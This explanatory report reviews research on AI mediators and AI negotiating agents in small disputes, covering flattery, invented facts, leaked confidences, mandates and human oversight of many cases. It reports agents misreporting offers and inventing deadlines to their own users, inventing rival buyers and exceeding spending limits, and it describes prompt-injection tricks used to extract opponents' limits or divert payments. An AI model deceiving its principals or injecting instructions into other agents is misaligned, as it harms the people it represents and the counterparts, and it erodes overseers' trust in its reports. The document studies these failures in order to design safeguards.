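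Both parties accepted the replacement in 65 of 75 pairs. The replacement kept the same price in 73 of the 75 and mostly added details, such as when to pay, how to transfer the domain and who would cover the fees. People offered a replacement were more satisfied with their final agreement than people who never had the interviews (5.64 against 4.90 on a seven-point scale) and thought it was fairer.

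Some of that difference may come from the attention the parties received rather than from the terms, since the comparison group was not interviewed. Nobody had to carry out the deal, so the experiment also could not show whether the extra terms were worth having. Still, the acceptance rate compares well with that of older software. Yang and Nyarko report that on Inspire, a research system that calculated better deals from numerical preferences, only 21 of 163 pairs with room for improvement found a better deal. The parties had to reopen the negotiation themselves, and many did not want to.

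### Drafting the agreement

The drafting software takes the accepted terms and the conversation and produces a text for the parties to sign. People do this poorly on their own. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, only 12 of the 75 pairs had added any terms besides the price to their first deal, and several of those 12 had only restated the price. All 75 AI drafts included terms besides the price.

The extra detail is risky because the software can add a promise that nobody discussed. Yang and Nyarko found side promises, which they call ancillary covenants, in 44 of the 75 drafts. Those parties had at least been interviewed about their interests. If similar software drafts the contractor's settlement, the homeowner may not notice a clause that gives up all future claims about the wiring.

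A platform can reduce this risk by marking where each clause came from, such as a message from the contractor, a document or the software's own suggestion. Each party would then approve the software's additions separately. These experiments did not test this precaution. Participants rated the AI drafts about as clear and easy to carry out as the deals people wrote themselves (6.21 against 6.17 out of seven).

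### Flattery that hardens positions

In Bergen and Kraus's first study, 36.6% of the software's messages contained affirming content, compared with 18.9% of the professionals'. Students who used the software rated the three issues an average of 0.20 points more important afterward on a five-point scale, while those who talked to a professional rated them 0.36 points less important. People find it harder to give way on an issue that has become more important to them.

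Flattery is hard to spot in a transcript because each message looks harmless on its own. The contractor writes that the defects are trivial, and the software replies that this feeling is understandable after so much work. It later agrees that the homeowner has been unreasonable about access. After ten such messages, the contractor has heard nothing about how the homeowner sees the kitchen. The critic in the first study, which judged messages one at a time, rejected only 2.6% of them.

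For a second study with 22 new students, Bergen and Kraus changed the prompts. The dialogue module now had to limit its praise, challenge vague answers, ask how a roommate might see things differently and ask what the student would do if the plan failed. The critic could also issue warnings and had to reject messages that only validated the student. The share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%, slightly below the professionals' rate, and the critic intervened on 22.2% of messages.

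The fix may have weakened the mediator's effect on trust. Trust in the mediator still rose, from 3.00 to 3.41, but the increase was no longer statistically significant in this small group. Bergen and Kraus report that affirmation fell, but they don't show that the issues stopped growing in importance. The second study therefore shows that prompts can reduce flattery, but not whether reducing it makes people more flexible.

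Separate evidence suggests that it would. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who dealt with a flattering AI were less willing to repair a personal conflict than those who dealt with one that did not flatter, by 28% in an experiment with a hypothetical chat and 10% in one with a live chat. The flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

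The participants also trusted the flattering AI more and were more inclined to use it again. A platform that tunes its mediator for good satisfaction scores could therefore unintentionally make it more flattering. Counting the affirming messages in a whole conversation, as Bergen and Kraus recommend, is a better check for flattery than asking the parties whether they were satisfied. Comparing the counts for the two sides is also useful.

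### Invented facts

An AI mediator might invent a fact, such as writing that an inspector found damp behind the cupboards when no inspector has been to the house. In a transcript, an invention is a statement of fact that appears in no earlier message or document. Distortions are harder to catch because they have a source but misrepresent it. For example, if the contractor wrote that one hinge "might need adjusting", the mediator might summarise this as an admission of faulty work.

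Tan and colleagues checked all of GPT-4o's messages and found no made-up facts. The human annotators misunderstood the facts more often than GPT-4o did. But each dispute consisted of only four messages, so there was little to confuse. The risk of such errors is likely to be greater in a case with a week of chat and 50 attachments.

The usual countermeasure is to make the software work only from the case file (the documents and messages in that dispute). Every factual statement in a summary or proposal should link to the passage that supports it. If the file doesn't answer a question, the software should ask the parties instead of guessing. A second model can check that each passage supports the statement, and each party can correct its own summary, as on Dyspute.ai.

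Some informal evidence suggests that software can work this way. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, a practitioner describes giving an AI model the papers from 12 anonymised commercial disputes. The model was prompted to write a summary, list the possible outcomes of a trial, estimate their probabilities, calculate an expected value and then propose a settlement figure. Each figure was within 10% of the actual settlement.

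That is impressive if it holds up, but the practitioner had first carefully tuned the prompts, apparently on the same disputes, and was developing a commercial service based on the method. Agreement with the real settlements does not show that the facts behind each figure were right. Like an independent quote, a figure based on the file is harder for a party to change by exaggerating in the chat, though a party can still choose which documents to upload.

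A case file rarely contains all the relevant law. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentMediation, a system in which AI models play both the mediator and the parties. The system ran more than 14,000 mediations based on 330 real Chinese disputes. The mediator, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, cited only 30% of the legal provisions that human experts had listed for each case. With a search tool that supplied ten provisions, it cited 36%.

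So the search tool helped a little, but the mediator still missed most of the relevant law. This test measured omissions, and neither it nor the 12 commercial disputes shows how many inventions a case-file rule would prevent. Until someone measures that, an AI mediator for small claims should probably avoid statements about the law unless a lawyer has approved the wording in advance. (Invented legal authorities are more dangerous still in an award, which the parties cannot refuse.)

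### Leaked confidences

Suppose the contractor tells the AI mediator in a private session that wages are due on Friday. The mediator could leak this directly by telling the homeowner, or more subtly by asking the homeowner, "Would paying before Friday be possible, in return for a lower price?" Reviewers can check transcripts for such leaks by looking for information in one party's chat that could only have come from the other party's private session.

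A proposal can also reveal what a party told the mediator in confidence. If the AI mediator suddenly suggests that the contractor repair the cupboards, the homeowner can guess that the contractor has offered to. Kolin points out that human mediators work under duties of confidentiality and ethical limits that an AI may not follow. People may also tell software more than they would tell a person. The studies Yang and Nyarko review disagree on this, but some found that people were less afraid of being judged by a machine.

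The strongest protection is to keep the information away from the software that communicates with the other side. Bergen and Kraus's system deals with one party at a time and has no information about the others, so a homeowner could not trick it into revealing the contractor's secrets. But, as they acknowledge, it also cannot find trades that depend on knowing what both sides want.

Yang and Nyarko's design is a reasonable compromise. The interviewing module worked from the original deal and the parties' open chat, and a separate drafting module received both parties' interviews. The drafting module didn't chat with the parties, so neither could question it about what the other had said. But the main results measure acceptance and satisfaction, not how often a draft revealed something a party had said in its interview.

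A platform could require the software to ask before it uses a private fact. The contractor would then see the question about Friday before the other side did and could block it. Leaving sensitive questions until after the price is settled also helps, because a leak then does less damage. To test for leaks, the platform owner can put a made-up detail, such as an unusual date, in one side's private session and then search the other side's chat for it.

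### Pressure to settle

A mediator can put pressure on people without threatening them. Signs of this in a transcript include a new proposal straight after each refusal, repeated reminders of what a trial would cost, and requests for concessions that all go to the same party. An AI mediator can keep this up long after the homeowner is tired.

Hale and Gratch suggest that AI mediators lean towards evaluative mediation, in which the mediator proposes solutions as well as helping the parties talk. GPT-5, for example, often suggested trades. A party who hears a suggestion after every second or third message may start to feel that refusing is rude, although the frequent suggestions do not prove that GPT-5 pressured anyone, and one side still walked away in 47% of its disputes.

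Some people are especially likely to give in. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, AI models played the parties and another AI model rated their satisfaction. When all parties were told to put the others' interests first, 97% of mediations ended in agreement, but satisfaction was only 53 out of 100, compared with 61 for parties told to look for a solution that suited everyone. The ratings agreed only weakly with those of legal experts, so the exact gap means little, but the pattern is plausible. A platform that measured only its settlement rate would count these cases as successes.

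The simplest countermeasure is the cap on the number of proposals, which also limits what votes reveal. Yun and colleagues' results suggest that the cap would do little harm, since the AI mediators that spoke up fastest were among the least effective. After a refusal, the software could also be required to ask what was wrong with the terms before it suggests new ones. Before a party accepts, the software should remind them that they can say no.

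Parties seem willing to refuse a proposal when they can do so safely. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, either person could reject the replacement and keep the original deal, and in ten of the 75 pairs at least one did. Refusal is harder for a homeowner whose alternative is a trial, so that result probably understates the pressure to accept in a real dispute.

The practitioner with the 12 commercial disputes plans a service that would show the parties a short report and then a more sophisticated analysis, to build their confidence in the AI before it names a figure. A good analysis would help them make an informed choice, but the plan needs more care because, if the analysis is wrong, the parties will already have learned to trust it.

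### Unequal treatment by language or group

An AI mediator could treat the parties unequally without saying anything offensive. It might ask a building firm for its reasons but a homeowner for proof, or summarise one side's account in five sentences and the other's in two. Such a difference in a single transcript could have an innocent reason, so it becomes convincing evidence of unequal treatment only when it recurs across many cases.

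Yun and colleagues gave their simulated parties American, Korean or Chinese cultural profiles. The AI mediators achieved less as the profiles moved further from American norms. This effect was systematic, though smaller than the effect of a party's temper or bargaining style. The profiles were short summaries of national averages, which are a poor guide to any real Korean or Chinese person, and all the parties wrote in English.

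Language could matter more. Li and colleagues found that AI messages were much harder to read than human ones, which is a burden for anyone with limited English or little schooling. An AI mediator might also give more weight to a polished statement from the firm's office than to a hurried one from the homeowner's phone. Tan and colleagues suspected that grammar mistakes had similarly influenced their human evaluators.

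Short messages are an easy improvement. Bergen and Kraus had their critic enforce a limit of three sentences and one question, but did not test whether this helped weaker readers. To look for bias, the platform owner can run the same case twice with the parties' names or backgrounds exchanged and compare the questions, summaries and proposed prices. The owner can also compare runs of the same case in two languages, with a fluent speaker checking that the translation has not changed the facts. The experiments described here provide no evidence on how results differ between languages, so a platform that offers mediation in Spanish or Mandarin needs to run this test before it accepts cases in those languages.

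## Letting AI agents bargain for the parties

An AI mediator works for both sides, but a party can also have its own agent, which makes and answers offers while that person is at work or asleep. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use such agents to negotiate with suppliers. A homeowner with one dispute has to get the agent's instructions right the first time, whereas companies like these can refine theirs over thousands of deals.

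### Writing the mandate

A mandate is a party's set of instructions to its agent. It covers the goal, the limits, how to trade one issue against another, what the agent may disclose and when it must ask. The contractor with the $20,000 claim might write this one:

| Part | Instruction to the agent |
|---|---|
| Goal | Settle for as much as possible, and soon. Open at $18,500 and aim for $15,500. |
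| Limit | Never accept a deal worth less than $12,000. |
| Trade-offs | To value an offer, subtract $100 for each week's wait for payment, and $800 if the deal includes repairing the cupboards. |
| Disclosure | Share the contract, invoice and photographs. Never reveal the limit or that wages are due on Friday. Do not invent anything. |
| Ask first | Before promising any other work, agreeing to instalments or giving up future claims. |
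| Stop | After ten offers, or at 5 p.m. on Thursday, and report the best offer so far. |

The trade-offs let the agent compare offers that differ in more than price. An offer of $14,000 in two weeks, with the cupboards repaired, is worth $13,000 to the contractor. That makes it worse than $13,500 today with no repairs.

Now suppose the homeowner is away next week and offers $14,500 today if the contractor repairs the cupboards the week after. The agent subtracts $800, gets $13,700 and ranks this above the $13,500. But the contractor's crew is free only next week, which the contractor left out of the instructions because it seemed obvious. After that, the crew is on another job, where a delay would cost $2,500. The deal is therefore worth $11,200, which is below the limit, even though the agent followed every instruction.

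Something similar happened in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which Claude interviewed people for less than ten minutes each and then traded belongings on their behalf. One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned, which he had probably never thought to rule out.

A useful default is to require the agent to ask about any term for which the mandate sets no value. Under that rule, the agent would have asked about the repair date. But the questions also interrupt the contractor, and if there are twenty of them, delegating the negotiation may save little effort.

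Some consultation with the user does seem to help an agent negotiate better deals. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations on eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. In one version, the agent had its user's preferences in writing and worked alone. In the other, it could consult a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, before and during the talks, and needed the user's consent to the final deal. The second version earned that side 13.7% more on average. The gain was 7.0% when the user talked with the agent at the start but gave only passive replies afterwards, and there was no gain when the user only gave uninformative replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

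The gains were largest in simple haggling over one sum and statistically insignificant in two games about dividing several goods. Only one side had a user present, so much of that side's gain presumably came out of the other side's share. A building firm with an employee available to answer its agent's questions may therefore do better than a homeowner who wrote a mandate and is away at work.

### How researchers have tested agents

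*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for AI agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over purchases, a rental and a job contract, for a total of 180,098 negotiations.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models, from GPT-3.5 to the much stronger o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The models haggled over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and homes, for up to 30 rounds. Each buyer had one of five budgets. The lowest was below the seller's cost, so those negotiations should have ended without a deal.

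*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a whole market, in which up to 100 customers' agents looked for meals or building services among 300 businesses' agents. *Project Deal* was smaller but used real goods. In December 2025, agents for 69 Anthropic employees made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the items.

None of these experiments involved a dispute. Someone who fails to buy a chair can look for another, but a contractor who fails to settle with this homeowner probably ends up in court.

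### Reaching a deal on good terms

Vaccaro and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-4.5, score each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals, although they earned slightly less from the deals they made in the rental and job talks. Dominant agents claimed more in their deals but had longer conversations and ended more often without agreement. MIT Sloan describes one agent told to use "ruthless tactics", which did badly because other agents kept walking away. Another was told to behave like a therapist while using what it learned to get every possible dollar, and it did well on both counts. A polite agent with a firm limit is probably the sensible choice for the contractor.

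A high deal rate can also be a sign of poor bargaining. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B closed more deals than most but made little profit on them. GPT-4o-mini had the best margins but closed too few deals. Weak buyer agents sometimes kept haggling until the 30-round limit, even after the seller had named a final price.

Delay can reduce the value of a deal nearly as much as a bad price. In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), AI agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time but took 2.98 rounds on average, while perfectly rational bargainers would have needed 1.25. The agents secured 95.4% of the possible gain when delay was not penalized, but only 66.2% when the researchers applied a penalty for each round. Two agents can exchange offers in seconds, so on a dispute platform this loss matters mainly when a person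 has to answer questions between rounds.

Agents also give too much weight to the first offer they see. In Magentic Marketplace, every model chose the first proposal it received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely waited to compare it with others. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that opening offers largely determined the final terms. The agents in that study worked out early what the other side valued but did not reliably use this to get something in return for their concessions. For example, the contractor's agent might learn that the homeowner needs a working kitchen by December, then offer an early repair without charging for it. Making agents state what they wanted for each concession did not make the final agreements more efficient.

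This is why the sample mandate specifies an opening figure. A platform could also collect both sides' opening offers before showing either, so that neither agent starts from the other's number.

### Keeping to the limit

The clearest failures are deals that a party has forbidden. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its buyer had $500 to spend. Across all budgets in the same research, Qwen2.5-7B overspent in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3% and DeepSeek-R1 in 1.7%. The agents overspent when the budget was below the retail price, so they would have hurt the people with the least to spend.

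The o3 model had the strongest overall results but overspent in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini, which also made fewer deals and so had fewer chances to overspend. All these models are old now, and newer ones may do better, but a platform does not need to rely on that, because ordinary code can calculate what an offer is worth under the mandate and block any acceptance below $12,000.

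Code cannot make an agent bargain hard above the limit. Buyers with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and they got discounts up to nine percentage points smaller than buyers with tight budgets. Some revealed their budget when the seller asked, although their instructions discouraged it, and then paid more than the list price.

One solution is to keep the limit out of the agent's instructions so that the agent cannot reveal it. The instructions would include the target of $15,500, and the platform would tell the agent only whether a particular offer was acceptable. The agent might bargain less skilfully because it could not plan its concessions around the limit. Nobody in these experiments tried this approach.

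### Manipulation by the other side

Inject+Voss was one of the competition's most successful agents at claiming value. It used prompt injection, which means sending a message that a model mistakes for an instruction from its own operator. It asked its opponents to list three offers, from their opening to their best and final one, and promised that it would not see the answers. Many agents gave away their position, and Inject+Voss then pushed for the best figure. The other agents' simulated satisfaction ratings put it in the bottom 12%, but that may not matter to a firm that expects never to deal with the same homeowner again.

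Bansal and colleagues let businesses put fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and false system instructions in their descriptions. These tricks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prompt injections often diverted all payments made by GPT-4o and two small open models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable to the strongest version in one of the two markets. Choosing the model carefully therefore helps a lot, though new tricks will presumably appear.

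If a dispute platform has agents exchange offers in fixed fields for the price, payment date and repairs, they would have much less opportunity to manipulate each other. A filter or the AI mediator would screen any free text before it reached the other agent. However, agents would find it harder to discover terms that the form has no field for.

Agents can also mislead the other side without being told to. Pan and colleagues found that agents made false or unsupported statements to the other side, or offered terms outside the negotiation, about twice as often when their own user was present. One agent threatened to turn to buyers who did not exist. This behaviour was unrelated to how much the agent earned, so a contractor whose agent invents a rival offer risks a challenge to the settlement for no apparent benefit.

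### When one side has the stronger model

In the consumer experiment, the researchers treated negotiations between two DeepSeek-R1 agents as evenly matched, then replaced one agent with a weaker model. Buyers with the weaker agent paid up to about 2% more, and sellers with the weaker agent received 9.5% less on average.

*Project Deal* found a similar result with real belongings. Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two of the runs each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the small Haiku 4.5 as their agent. People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less; the average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

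Those differences are 12% to 13% of the average price. If the same proportion applied to a $13,500 settlement, the stronger model would be worth up to $1,800, but nobody has tested that. Opus may also have found better opportunities to trade, in which case the differences overstate its skill at haggling. Anthropic sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the better one is worth having.

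The people with the weaker agent mostly did not notice. On a seven-point scale where four meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. They could see the results of all four runs when they chose. A homeowner on a real platform would see only one result, and so would be even less likely to spot a poor one.

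A stronger agent on one side can occasionally help the other side too. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three people traded coloured chips, and some let Gemini 2.5 Flash trade for them. The agents proposed such good exchanges that players without an agent gained 21.6% more. But that game had many trades that suited both sides. When price is the only issue, whatever a better agent wins comes from the other party.

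### Making the contest more equal

The most direct remedy is for the platform to provide one model and require both sides to use it. That removes the gap between models, but one side can still write better instructions than the other. Every agent in the competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, yet their results varied widely. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes a separate market experiment by Imas and colleagues, in which results varied more among agents with human-written prompts than among people bargaining directly.

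In *Project Deal*, by contrast, telling Claude to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices or sales. The most likely explanation is that its participants put less effort into their instructions. Most made a remark or two in a short interview, while the competitors wrote detailed prompts and revised them after seeing results. The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by analysing both sides' priorities and setting a walk-away point. A firm with 200 cases a year can afford to develop an agent like NegoMate. The platform should therefore give both sides the same tested bargaining instructions and let them fill in only the mandate.

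If firms insist on bringing their own agents, the platform can at least require standard disclosures. Each side would learn which model the other is using, who wrote its instructions and whether a person is available to answer its questions. The disclosures need to come before the talks, together with an offer of an equally strong agent, because learning about a disadvantage hardly helps a homeowner who can't fix it.

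A cap on rounds prevents two agents from haggling endlessly, but it does little to narrow the gap between their prices. A reasonable starting point seems to be ten offers each, with simultaneous bids at the end so that neither side has the last word.

Because the mandates are in writing, the platform can also replay a case with the agents swapped. If the contractor gets $14,800 with its own agent and $13,200 with the homeowner's, the agents are affecting the result more than the facts of the dispute are. The overseer could then offer both sides a new negotiation in which their agents use the same model.

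### Approving the mandate or the final terms

The platform can ask for human approval before the talks, when the party signs the mandate, or afterwards, when there are terms to accept. Reviewing the mandate before signing it catches a mistyped limit or a permission to disclose something sensitive before it does damage. The review takes perhaps ten minutes and causes no delay later. But it does not catch the missing repair date, because the contractor would check the mandate against the same assumptions that produced it.

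The contractor would probably notice the date in a finished agreement. By reviewing the final terms before approving them, the contractor can also catch breached limits and promises the agent had no authority to make. But by then it is too late to take back confidential information the agent has revealed, and the contractor can't tell whether the homeowner would have paid another $1,000.

An agent's own account of a deal is not a reliable basis for approving it. In 14.3% of games in the study by Pan and colleagues, agents misled or put unjustified pressure on the user they represented. One reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Another said it would finalise the deal unless its user objected within two minutes, though there was no time limit. The platform should therefore show the exact terms from its own records beside the mandate, and highlight anything the mandate does not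 cover.

Final approval takes time and lets people reopen the price. A firm could routinely reject the first agreement and ask for another $500. To discourage this, both sides should approve privately and at the same time, and any new offer after a refusal should count towards the cap.

Asking a person to approve every offer is probably too much. In *Choose Your Agent*, 243 people each tried an adviser that suggested trades, a coach that commented on their own ideas and a delegate that acted alone. The adviser was the favorite of 44% and the delegate of 19%, but only access to the delegate significantly increased the group's gains. With the other two, people changed or ignored good proposals. However, players in that game knew exactly what each chip was worth. The contractor knows things about the crew that the agent does not, so stepping in would be more valuable than it was in the game.

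For a dispute the size of the contractor's, the platform should require both approvals and let the agent work alone between them unless it has a question. *Project Deal* did not require final approval, and Anthropic itself says agents should not work this way in the real world. For a $40 refund, a signed mandate may be enough.

### When an agent's acceptance binds its principal

Suppose the contractor's agent breaches its limit and accepts $11,500, and the homeowner wants to hold the contractor to the deal. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) offers countries standard rules for such cases. Under Article 7, any procedure the parties have agreed on determines whose action the acceptance was. If they have agreed on none, it belongs to the person who uses the system for such actions, here most likely the contractor.

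The contractor could not disown the acceptance "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected". Other rules of law may still affect the consequences. For example, the contractor might argue mistake. Who ultimately pays for the agent's error is a separate question of liability.

Parties are free to agree on a procedure, so a platform can avoid most of this uncertainty through its terms. These could provide that an agent's acceptance has no effect until its principal confirms it. If the platform allows agents to settle small claims without confirmation, the terms should say so plainly and state the maximum amount.

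The model law has force only in countries that adopt it, and the UN Information Service (2024) describes it as a framework for international contracts. A contractor and a homeowner in the same town therefore depend on their own country's law. The European Law Institute adopted model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that businesses could put in their contracts, but the institute had not approved them as of May.

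## Supervising many negotiations at once

Software can run hundreds of negotiations in parallel, but the person supervising them can't read any faster. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when reviewers face more decisions than they can check and start approving them by reflex. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. An overseer with 400 cases therefore needs a routine for choosing which ones to read.

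### The screen and the alerts

A good screen lists open cases by urgency, with each one's deadline, latest event and number of proposals so far. Opening a case shows both private chats, the documents, the bids and stated limits, and any proposal the software is about to send. Few people will watch the talks live. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), software developers rarely monitored their AI agents in real time, and they missed subtle errors when they quickly scanned longer tasks. The overseer mostly depends on alerts, and five events should trigger one.

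| Event | What triggers the alert | First response | How the alert can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled case | Three days without activity | Send a private note asking what is holding things up | The party may be taking legal advice |
| Abusive language | A message scores above a set level | Hold the message and ask the sender to rephrase it | Quiet threats score low, while a plain account of someone else's abuse scores high |
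| One-sided proposal | One side would get over 80% of the range between the stated limits | Hold the proposal and check it against the documents | A false limit makes a lopsided price look fair |
| Signs of coercion | A party suddenly gives in, or answers yes to a private question about threats | Pause the deadline and speak to that party alone | Frightened people often write politely |
| Request for a person | A party presses a button or asks in the chat | Reply by a promised time | The software may not recognise an indirect request |

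The contractor's case shows how the price alert can fail. If both sides state their true limits of $12,000 and $15,000, a proposal of $14,900 gives the contractor $2,900 of the $3,000 range, or 97%, so the software holds it. But if the contractor claims to need $14,800, the stated range is only $200 wide and $14,900 is exactly in the middle, so no alert goes off. The overseer would need outside evidence, such as an independent quote for the defects, to see that anything was wrong.

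A safety check before the talks misses threats that start later, so the platform should repeat the check privately during the talks. In *Electronic Health Record–Based Screening for Intimate Partner Violence*, Lenert, Rheingold and colleagues (2024) tested a system that had clinic patients answer questions on the examination-room computer and discreetly alerted the clinician. It identified 1.5% of patients as victims of a partner's violence in the past year, compared with 0.1% for the clinics' usual spoken questions. A party at home has less privacy than a patient in a clinic, so a platform should also let people ask for a call at a safe time. If an answer is worrying, the overseer could screen for coercion and refer unsuitable cases directly to court, as Australia's family mediators must do, according to *Efficacy of family mediation and the role of family violence*.

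The mildest response to any alert is a private note. The overseer might ask the homeowner whether a proposal is clear, without hinting at the contractor's limit. A stronger response is to hold or correct a message. If the software has already misled someone, the overseer should send the correction to everyone who saw the error.

Before taking over the talks, the overseer should stop the software's messages, tell both sides that a person is now in charge, and read the chats. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge such a handover and, separately, how long they take to gain competent control. Gaining competent control could easily take an hour in a case with 50 attachments. The overseer should end the talks only as a last resort, when someone is in danger or cannot freely refuse.

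### A month of 400 cases

In a hypothetical month, a platform handles 400 cases, of which 20 are harmful because someone is under threat, has been misled or is about to accept badly lopsided terms. The alerts flag 16 of the harmful cases (80%) and miss 4. They also wrongly flag 38 of the other 380 cases (10%), so the overseer has 54 cases to read. At 15 minutes each, that takes 13.5 hours.

About 70% of the alerts are false, and that share would rise if the AI mediator improved. If only 4 in 400 cases were harmful, the same alerts would flag about 43, of which 3 would be harmful. An overseer who has just opened a dozen harmless cases may well skim the next one. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software professionals handle permission requests from AI agents, described paying less attention as the requests became familiar.

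To look for the 4 missed cases, the overseer could read 50 of the 346 unflagged ones at random. The chance that all 4 are among the 296 unread cases is

296/346 × 295/345 × 294/344 × 293/343 ≈ 0.53

so the overseer has about a 47% chance of finding at least one. This takes another 12.5 hours. A 90% chance would require reading about 150 cases, or almost 38 hours.

Reading cases at random is therefore a poor way to find the people being harmed. Lowering the alert threshold would probably work better. If a lower threshold caught 19 of the harmful cases but flagged 30% of the harmless ones, the overseer would read 133 cases, 79 more than before, and find three more harmful ones. That is about 26 extra cases for each additional harmful one, compared with 87 for random reading. But 86% of the alerts would be false, and the alerts would still miss any kind of harm that nobody had thought to look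 for.

The random sample is meant to find those kinds of harm. Over six similar months, reading 50 unflagged cases a month gives about a 98% chance of finding at least one harmful case that the alerts missed. If a firm turns out to have been threatening people by phone, the owner can add a question about phone calls.

An old audit is weak evidence about a changed system. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) calculated what share of transactions fraud teams could safely approve without review. In one data set, the share was 84.4% if error rates stayed constant, but only 5.4% if they could drift in each period by 2.5% of the permitted limit. A dispute platform should therefore audit again whenever it changes the model, the prompts or the types of case it accepts.

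Reading the 54 flagged cases and the random 50 takes 26 hours. If each of the 16 harmful cases also needs an hour of calls, the month's oversight takes 42 hours, or about six minutes per case on the platform. At $60 an hour, that costs $6.30 per case, far less than a mediator would charge. One part-time overseer could cover the hours, but alerts arrive at night and in bunches, and a coercion alert cannot wait until the next working day, so the platform needs at least a second trained person on call.

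All these figures hold only if the overseer recognises harm when reading about it. An overseer who recognises only half of the harmful cases among the alerts would spend the same 26 hours reading but stop only 8 of the 20.

### What people miss when they check machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A supervisor can follow bad advice, such as by approving a $14,900 proposal because the software scored it as fair, or fail to act because no alert went off. The second error matters most for the 346 unflagged cases, but some experiments leave it out. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, could not measure it because every participant saw some advice before having a chance to correct anything.

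*Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

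The bias is not always so strong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four studies all used experts on realistic work. Trained mediators may therefore do better than most experimental subjects, although the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar job.

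The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work, so rejecting a proposal on an overseer's screen should take no more clicks than approving it.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a quiet case on a platform. Thirty-six people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a defect that broke a requirement but passed the visible checks. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

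People were more careful after a visible failure, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but an overseer who has just caught a bad proposal may be skimming again two cases later.

### Whether the person improves the result

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policy documents and argued that most evidence contradicts their central assumption, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People follow wrong advice and override good advice. American judges, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Green also argued that the promise of human oversight makes flawed systems look safe and shifts the blame from the leaders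 who chose them to the employees who operate them.

He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show by experiment that people can oversee it. A platform owner could run a similar test before launch by giving trainee overseers 40 closed cases, ten with a harm added, and counting how many of the ten they find. If they find only three, the owner should fix the overseers' screen or the staffing before accepting real disputes.

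*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The shortfall was 0.23 on a standardised scale where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium, and it was concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between set options. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

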